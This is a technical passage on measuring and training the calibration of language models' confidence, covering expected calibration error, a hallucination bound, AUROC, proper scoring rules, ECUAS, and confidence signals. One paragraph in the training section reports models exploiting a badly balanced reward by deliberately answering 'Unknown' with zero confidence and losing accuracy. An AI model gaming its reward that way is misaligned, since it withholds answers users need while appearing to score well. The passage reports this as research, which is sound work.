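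The ECE of zero also depends on the mix of questions. With three history questions for every medical one, the same model would be right 80% of the time and have an ECE of 0.1. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a set of questions together. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues this about a commercial classifier whose maker advertises calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mail, and the classifier gives the same email the same probability at both. Suppose half of the first company's mail is spam, and 70% of its emails with a score of 0.7 are spam. If only a tenth of the second company's mail is spam, and each kind of mail otherwise looks the same at both companies, then by Bayes' rule about 21% of the second company's emails with that score are spam. Molas advises users to treat the outputs as scores and recalibrate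 them on their own labelled examples.

Training a model to report better confidence may not solve this. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked the models' accuracy. In other domains it tracked how concentrated a model's answers were on one option, which can be high even when that option is wrong. The ability to predict this concentration appeared early in training and carried over to new datasets, while the ability to predict accuracy appeared later and stayed limited to questions close to the training data. A low ECE on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on other subjects.

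The obvious remedy is to compute calibration error separately for each group. Someone must choose the groups and assign every question to one, and the model may still be miscalibrated in a group nobody thought of. This also takes much more data. If an evaluator divides 1,000 answers among 20 subjects and ten bins, each subject has five answers per bin on average. With so few, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.7 will show an average gap of 0.17, nearly as large as the real gaps in the history and medicine example. Requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration, is even harder.

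The extra data connects calibration more closely to truth-tracking. Model A is calibrated over all its answers but miscalibrated in any group where its accuracy isn't 70%. As the groups get smaller, a model has to separate right answers from wrong ones more finely to stay calibrated. In the extreme case, where each group is a single answer, only a model that gives a probability of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would be calibrated.

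### Calibration and errors in pretrained models

Calibration also appears in a theorem about why pretrained models produce falsehoods, but there it is a property of the model's probability distribution over texts. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to prompts and abstentions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

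Take a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error, with "I don't know" counted as valid. Assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the training distribution and p̂(x) the probability the model gives it. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors, as a share of everything it writes, including abstentions.

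The proof turns the model into a classifier. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The classifier calls a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and |V| is the number of valid texts, then

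err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The bound follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) chance of appearing in the quiz. If it rejects a valid text, that text lies below the 1/|E| threshold. When δ is 0, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in training. In training, all of that probability belongs to valid texts. In the model, valid texts below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

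Suppose the texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, 364 of them wrong. A model trained without the date gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the quiz wrong. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

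The model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know". But if the training text always gave a date, δ would then be 1, and the bound would fall below zero. In this sense, a model that abstains more often than its training text is miscalibrated.

### Facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern, the theorem relates errors to the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, sr is 2/10. Alan Turing found that this share estimates the probability that the next example will be about something not yet seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the more items occur only once in a sample, the more unseen ones are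 likely to remain.

With N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If N is a billion, a fifth of the examples are singletons and δ is 0, the error rate on birthdays must be at least 18.9%. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%, because the allowance for chance is then about 12 points.

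A calibrated model can have an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs such a model, which memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does, and when it does answer, it picks at random.

If the singleton rate sr is 0, as it nearly is for the capitals of countries, the theorem guarantees nothing. It also doesn't cover every kind of error. People usually mention books and articles in several places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles.

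Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate started near 0% and rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. This drop is consistent with the bound, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

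### Two meanings of calibration

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allows a model's confidence to match its accuracy without the model producing falsehoods, although the title could suggest otherwise. A model that has never seen a person's birthday could output "3 July, with a probability of 1 in 365", and its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated. It could also output "I don't know" and make no error. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training.

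The theorem's δ is also much weaker than ECE, because it compares totals at a single threshold. A model that had learned nothing about language and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

Pretraining nevertheless tends to make δ small. The training objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to its training texts. Suppose we multiplied the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the penalty would change as s moved away from 1. If δ isn't 0, some small adjustment to s would reduce the penalty, and training should lead to it if the model is flexible enough.

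In multiple-choice tests the two meanings nearly coincide, because the whole answer is one letter and the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

### What developers report

Few developers have published comparable results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine major model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine had results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. The reviewers describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases.

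Two system cards from September 2026 also report hallucination figures that don't involve confidence scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 divides Mythos 5.1's replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and abstained, and gives a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 0.57. It has no section on calibration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports the error rate on flagged conversations and also the share of replies that repeat the flagged error.

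Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission of calibration scores to convention rather than difficulty, since most benchmarks already provide the data needed to measure calibration. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat its absence as a methodological flaw. But if developers reported only the expected calibration error (ECE), they could bring it close to 0 by using the model's average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Readers would also need the reliability diagram, the number of answers in each bin and a breakdown by subject to interpret the score.

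## Ranking measures and proper scoring rules

A model's confidence helps to find its mistakes to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A low expected calibration error (ECE), such as model A's, doesn't show that a model has this property. Ranking measures measure only discrimination, while proper scoring rules combine it with calibration in one number.

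### AUROC

The usual ranking measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. (The curve plots the share of right answers above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off.)

Models A and B each got 70 of 100 questions right, so each has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A gave every answer 70%. All its pairs are ties, and its AUROC is 0.5, which is what random confidence scores would get. B's pairs are more varied:

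| B's confidence in the right answer | B's confidence in the wrong answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 57 × 27 = 1,539 | 1,539 |
| 99% | 99% | 57 × 3 = 171 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 13 × 27 = 351 | 175.5 |
| 80% | 99% | 13 × 3 = 39 | 0 |

B's AUROC is 1,800 / 2,100, or 0.857, well ahead of A's. A has the better ECE (0 against 0.214). B is therefore the better choice for deciding which answers to check, and A for estimating how many of the answers are wrong.

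### How AUROC misleads

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. If B had stated 99% and 98% instead of 99% and 80%, its AUROC would still be 0.857, although its stated confidence would give a user little reason to doubt any of its answers.

AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 90% on each, and 30% of hard questions correctly, with a stated confidence of 30% on each. Its AUROC is 0.5 on a test with only easy questions or only hard ones, but 0.81 on a test with 100 of each. The model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. An evaluator who sees only the 0.81 may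 assume it does both.

Comparing models is harder still, because a model's AUROC depends on which questions it gets wrong. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, liken comparing the AUROC of two systems that give different answers to comparing two systems on different datasets. For example, suppose B learns the answers to the 27 questions it got wrong at 80% confidence, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 97%, but its AUROC falls from 0.857 to 0.29, because its three remaining errors are all at 99% confidence and no right answer ranks above them.

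### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule gives each answer a penalty that depends on its confidence score q and its correctness label y (1 or 0). The evaluator averages the penalties, and a lower average is better. The two most common rules are:

- Brier score: (q − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln q for a right answer, −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

Both are proper, meaning that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should report its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score is

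p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q = p. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected penalty is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at q = p.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, a forecaster with p = 0.7 would do best by claiming certainty, because its expected penalty would be 0.30 if it reported 1 and 0.42 if it reported 0.7.

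Models A and B come out almost level on both rules:

| Model | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.207 | 0.607 |
| B, with 99.9% in place of 99% | 0.208 | 0.671 |

In the last row, B's stated confidence is 99.9% instead of 99%. Its Brier score barely changes, because the penalty for a single answer cannot exceed 1. Its logarithmic score rises enough to put B clearly behind A, because the penalty for each of the three confident errors increases from 4.6 to 6.9. One error at 100% confidence would make the logarithmic score infinite.

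### What the Brier score is made of

The near tie between A and B conceals two very different models. To see the difference, we can group the answers by confidence score and split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = Σ_k (n_k/N)(q_k − a_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a),

where group k has n_k of the N answers, confidence q_k and accuracy a_k, and a is the overall accuracy. The first sum is called reliability and measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution, the sum that is subtracted, measures how far accuracy differs between the groups. The final term is the base-rate uncertainty, which is what a model would score by stating its overall accuracy every time.

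| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
| B, corrected to 95% and 32.5% | 0 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.116 |

A has no calibration error and no resolution. B has a lot of both, and they nearly cancel. Once an engineer corrects B's numbers, the penalty for miscalibration disappears and its score drops to little more than half of A's. (Some researchers subtract resolution from uncertainty and call the result refinement, as in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), which describes the Brier score as a sum of calibration and refinement.)

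The uncertainty term makes a Brier score move with accuracy even when a model's knowledge of its own errors doesn't change. It is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Estienne and colleagues provide a real case, using 455 trivia questions and treating the probability of the whole answer as the confidence score:

| Model | Error rate | AUROC | Brier score | Uncertainty term |
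|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.1% | 0.923 | 0.132 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.4% | 0.855 | 0.057 | 0.060 |

The uncertainty terms follow from the error rates. Gemini's Brier score is less than half of Qwen's, but it is only about 5% better than Gemini could have got by stating 93.6% confidence every time. Qwen's is 30% better than it could have got with the equivalent constant confidence. Dividing each score by its uncertainty term makes the comparison fairer, but not entirely fair, because Gemini's errors were presumably on harder questions, and a figure based on only about 29 errors is noisy.

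### A proper score is an average over decisions

Choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores means deciding which mistakes matter most. Suppose a person relies on an answer if its confidence score is above a threshold t, and otherwise discards it. Relying on a wrong answer causes a loss of 2t, and discarding a right one causes a loss of 2(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is 2t(1 − p) from relying on it and 2(1 − t)p from discarding it, so relying on it has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.9 suits someone who loses nine times as much from relying on a wrong answer as from discarding a right one.

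*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score by adding up these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight. A wrong answer with confidence q incurs a cost at every threshold below q, and a right one at every threshold above q:

∫₀^q 2t dt = q² and ∫_q^1 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)².

If we weight each threshold by 1/(2t(1 − t)) instead, the same sums give −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, the logarithmic score. Apart from technical conditions that don't matter in practice, every proper scoring rule for right-or-wrong outcomes is a weighted average of this kind, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, which Schervish generalised in 1989.

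Here are the average costs for people with four different thresholds who take the models' confidence at face value:

| Threshold | A | B | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.160 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.110 |
| 0.90 | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.97 | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.042 |

At 0.75, B's user relies on all 100 answers, including the 27 wrong ones marked 80%, and would have been better off with A. At 0.90, the user discards everything marked 80%, and B is the better model. At 0.97, A is better again, because only 95% of the answers B marks 99% are right, which isn't reliable enough. The near-equal Brier scores average over people who should choose different models. Once B's probabilities are corrected, B is at least as good as A for everyone.

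The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic score's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, while the Brier score's stays constant, so the two can rank forecasts differently. An evaluator who knows how harmful each kind of error is can choose other weights. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), written for medical risk prediction, recommends uneven weights in that case. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1) to score AI agents' forecasts of their own success. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, and other values concentrate the weight on the thresholds that matter for the task.

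Even AUROC implicitly assigns costs to errors, so an evaluator cannot avoid choosing costs by using it. The statistician David Hand showed that, for a calibrated classifier, AUROC corresponds to an average over decisions with different error costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the implied distribution of costs undesirable.

### ECUAS, a score for answers and confidence together

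A model that produces its own answers can get a perfect Brier score by answering everything wrong and giving each answer a confidence of 0. Estienne and colleagues propose a family of measures, ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), that also accounts for the quality of the answers.

They imagine a user who can accept an answer or reject it. Accepting a right answer costs nothing, accepting a wrong one costs 1, and rejecting any answer costs γ, which could be the price of asking an expert. The user accepts when the stated chance of error, 1 − q, is at most γ. Since γ varies between users, ECUAS averages the cost over all values from 0 to 1, with weights proportional to γ^(n−1). For questions with many possible answers, the penalties are:

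| Version | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1 − q | 1 − q − ln(1 − q) |
| n = 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 + q² |

With n = 1, the average is the error rate plus the Brier score. The model that is always wrong with zero confidence now scores 1, the same as having every answer rejected. With n = 0, the penalty for a confident error is unlimited. Estienne and colleagues recommend this version when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, confidence matters less and less, and ECUAS approaches the error rate.

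ECUAS can detect failures that an ordinary proper score misses. Estienne and colleagues tested a classifier based on GPT-2, an old language model, that sorts news articles by topic. Its logarithmic score over all topics was 19% better than the score of a system that always output the overall topic frequencies. With n = 0, the classifier's ECUAS was no better than that system's, so its confidence had no value to someone deciding whether to accept its answers.

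ECUAS is a good summary for a buyer who has to choose one system and will take its confidence at face value. It's less suited to measuring truth-tracking, because a model can improve its score just by knowing more. It also doesn't separate A from B any better than the Brier score. A and B score 0.510 and 0.507 with n = 1, and 0.661 and 0.659 with n = 0.

The choice of n can also change which confidence method scores better. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with n = 0, confidence based on the probability of the answer scores 0.213, far better than the 0.503 for confidence stated in words. With n = 1, stated confidence is slightly better, at 0.113 compared with 0.121. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that ECUAS may be inappropriate for users who would set their own cut-off by trial and error, since they don't need the confidence scores to be probabilities.

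### Training models on a proper score

Subtracting ECUAS with n = 1 from 1 leaves accuracy minus the Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used this quantity to train models. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and its reward is

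y − (q − y)².

A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 scores exactly 0. If it instead gives an answer with probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never below 0 and rises with p, so the model should give its most probable answer.

The balance between the two terms matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberate error pays better for any p below about 0.65. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models would exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Its accuracy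 afterwards was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since p is more often below one half on hard questions. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the doubled penalty did no visible harm, while on another it reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

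Damani and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a similar version of HotpotQA:

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
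| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. But a model that is right 62.1% of the time could get a Brier score of 0.235 by always stating 62.1% confidence, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 was possible without distinguishing between answers. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model did learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though no better than the token probabilities of the model trained only on correctness.

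On six datasets from other domains, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone, and its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50. The reward contributed more than the extra reasoning, since asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Later experiments confirm the gain in calibration but are less encouraging about discrimination. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained the same model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR cut its ECE from 0.50 to 0.20 but raised its AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.54. They also found a larger drop in accuracy on mathematics, from 56.9% to 54.8%, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model, although the Llama model's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80. In Yu, Niu and colleagues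 (2026), *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, RLCR had a lower average ECE than correctness training for all three models tested, but also a lower AUROC. That comparison is weaker evidence because it used stated confidence for RLCR and agreement between repeated answers for correctness training.

*CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence both before and after reasoning, warns that methods which improve only one of ECE and AUROC can make the other worse. Training with a proper score should in principle improve both, since the expected score is best only when each answer gets its true probability. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why training may not achieve this. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than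 5% of their replies. A model learns only from the replies it generates, and they prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model states that value less often, so a model that nearly always states 95% has little chance to learn when 30% would score better.

During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted between a few high confidence values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. The finished model's accuracy differed by 39.1% between two mathematics tests, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7%. It still discriminated better than a model trained on correctness alone, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73 on mathematics benchmarks.

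Their remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then balance the examples so that low targets are as common as high ones. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, this training alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. When RLCR followed it, ECE was 0.18 and AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.31 and 0.69 for RLCR alone.

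## Where a model's confidence number comes from

Calibration and ranking measures need a confidence score, but a language model's answer doesn't come with one. An evaluator has to extract one, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Six signals from one answer

| Signal | What the evaluator reads | Access needed | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
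| Token probability | The probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | How expected this wording is after this prompt |
| Stated percentage | A number in the reply | Text only | The model's assessment of its answer, or a habit of giving certain numbers |
| Hedging words | "Probably", "might" and similar words | Text only, plus a judge | How sure the reply sounds |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model has to judge a proposed answer | Token probabilities | How well the answer seems to fit the question |
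| P(IK) | A prediction, made before answering, that the model knows the answer | Text, or a trained predictor | How hard the question is for this model |
| Correctness probe | The output of a small classifier | Internal activations and labelled answers | Whether the activations contain information about correctness |

(Evaluators can also sample several answers and measure how well they agree, but that takes more than one answer.)

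The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers score low even if every token is likely. Two tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.64, and ten give 0.11. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean,

exp[(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i],

where p_i is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.8. But averaging can hide the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 0.99 and a birth year at 0.3, its score is 0.88. Neither version adds up different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a model can be nearly certain of an answer and still give each wording a modest probability.

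P(True) avoids some of this because the model judges an answer that is already written. The evaluator shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", doesn't depend on any particular answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studies a yes-or-no version in which a model chooses between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. The model first tried each problem five times to establish which ones it could solve. Prompting alone didn't produce reliable choices. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that gives both choices equal weight. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.80 without reducing the model's ability to solve problems.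 Fine-tuning the model instead to output only the correct choice lowered the score to 0.41 and left it with 13% of its original problem-solving performance. Training a model to predict its ability can therefore make the prediction wrong by changing the ability.

A score based only on the question can still look good, because it separates easy questions from hard ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated such a score by setting it equal to the chance of success on each question. It had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

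### One answer scored in three contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so an answer has a different token probability after every prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short guess and a probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and computed the length-normalised token probability of the guess in three contexts:

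- after the bare question and the word "Answer:";
- after the same text, but with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply;
- after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

| Confidence score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" moved | 0.297 | 0.549 |
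| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

When the model is given the bare question, its stated confidence ranks answers better than token probability does, but with the original prompt it ranks them worse. The absolute difference in AUROC between the two signals averaged 0.145 with the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed the difference by 0.189. For ECE, the absolute difference averaged 0.304 and the change was 0.287. On each measure, the prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the confidence intervals excluded a tie.

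The average ECE of token probability hardly changes between contexts because it rises for some combinations and falls for others. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so for the same answers it looked too low in one context and too high in the other. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its stated confidence is always 85%, an error of 0.15. If its token probability is always 0.15 in the first context and 0.73 in the second, the errors are 0.55 and 0.03, so stated confidence is better calibrated in the first context and token probability in the second. If the model is right 40% of the time, with the same confidence values, the errors are 0.45 for stated confidence and 0.25 and 0.33 for token probability, so token probability is better calibrated in both contexts.

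Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word reply depends partly on how likely the model is to be brief.

The effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, and for four of the five main models it was small when the answer was a single multiple-choice letter. Recalibration doesn't remove it. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied. A company that sets a confidence threshold under one prompt should therefore recheck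 it whenever the prompt changes.

### Which signal is better calibrated

Published comparisons of stated confidence with computed scores disagree. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while in 2024 Shiyu Ni and colleagues found token probability better for less common questions. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve such studies, which used fifteen methods to get the computed score. The studies fully described the context for eleven of these methods, of which six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did.

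*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an ECE 0.286 to 0.582 higher than token probability did for every main model tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. But these models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, so any signal that tends to be high was bound to do badly. A finding that token probability is better calibrated therefore depends on the prompt, the way token probabilities are combined, the grading rule and the models' accuracy, as well as on the two signals.

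Tao and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 80 models on the same benchmark. They compared token probability, stated numbers and hedging words, using Llama 4 Maverick as a judge to convert the hedging words into a confidence score. Hedging words did about 10% better than the next signal on both ECE and AUROC. However, Tao and colleagues computed token probability over the whole response, including some reasoning, so much of that signal reflects how the reasoning was worded. They also checked the judge only on a small scale. It tended to give low confidence scores to replies that ignored the instructions, and because many of these replies were wrong, small models got a high AUROC without expressing any real doubt.

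The comparison of calibration with ranking depends less on which signal won. For hedging words, a model's ECE rank was almost unrelated to its AUROC rank, and for the other signals the two were only weakly related. Accuracy didn't predict AUROC rank either. Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was right 67% of the time, about 15 points less than GPT-4.1, but its confidence scores were among the best on all three signals. Someone choosing a model to flag its own errors would learn little from its ECE or its accuracy.

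### When the wording changes but the meaning doesn't

If two prompts ask for the same thing, or two answers mean the same thing, a good confidence score should stay the same. If the meaning of the answer changes, the score should usually change too. Xia and colleagues turned these requirements into three measures, none of which needs correctness labels:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence in one answer across reworded prompts, averaged over questions.
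- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation across answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is the average difference in confidence between the most common answer and the rarest one, compared with the average difference among versions of the most common answer.

(This sensitivity concerns changes of meaning and isn't Nozick's condition.)

One study tested nine models on four sets of questions. For one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 5% to 95% depending on how the model was asked for it. P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00, while estimates from a separate model trained to predict correctness stayed between 0.28 and 0.32.

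Steady scores can also be uninformative. Asked for the genre of the television comedy *Amen*, Mistral's large model produced several answers, including drama and reggae, and stated 85% to 95% confidence in each, while P(True) gave values as far apart as 0.05 and 0.75. Across all the models, P(True) had the highest AUROC but was less robust than the trained predictor. The trained predictor had the best Brier score but scored lower on sensitivity than random numbers, which only P(True) and token probability beat.

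Stated confidence was the least robust signal, though its test was harder. Xia and colleagues varied the scale and switched between numbers and phrases when they asked for stated confidence, but they only reworded the instruction to answer when they tested the other signals. All the rewordings asked for a brief answer, which may be why token probability looked fairly robust here but not in Kim and Kang's experiment. The sensitivity measure also doesn't account for the direction of a change, so confidence that rises for a wrong answer scores as well as confidence that falls.

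Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate. On average, the stated probability was only 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the usual form of the right answer scored 0.114 higher than an alternative form, which scored slightly below the wrong answer. Answers to unrelated questions averaged 0.18, so stated confidence was much better at identifying irrelevant answers than plausible wrong ones.

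### Hedging words as ranges

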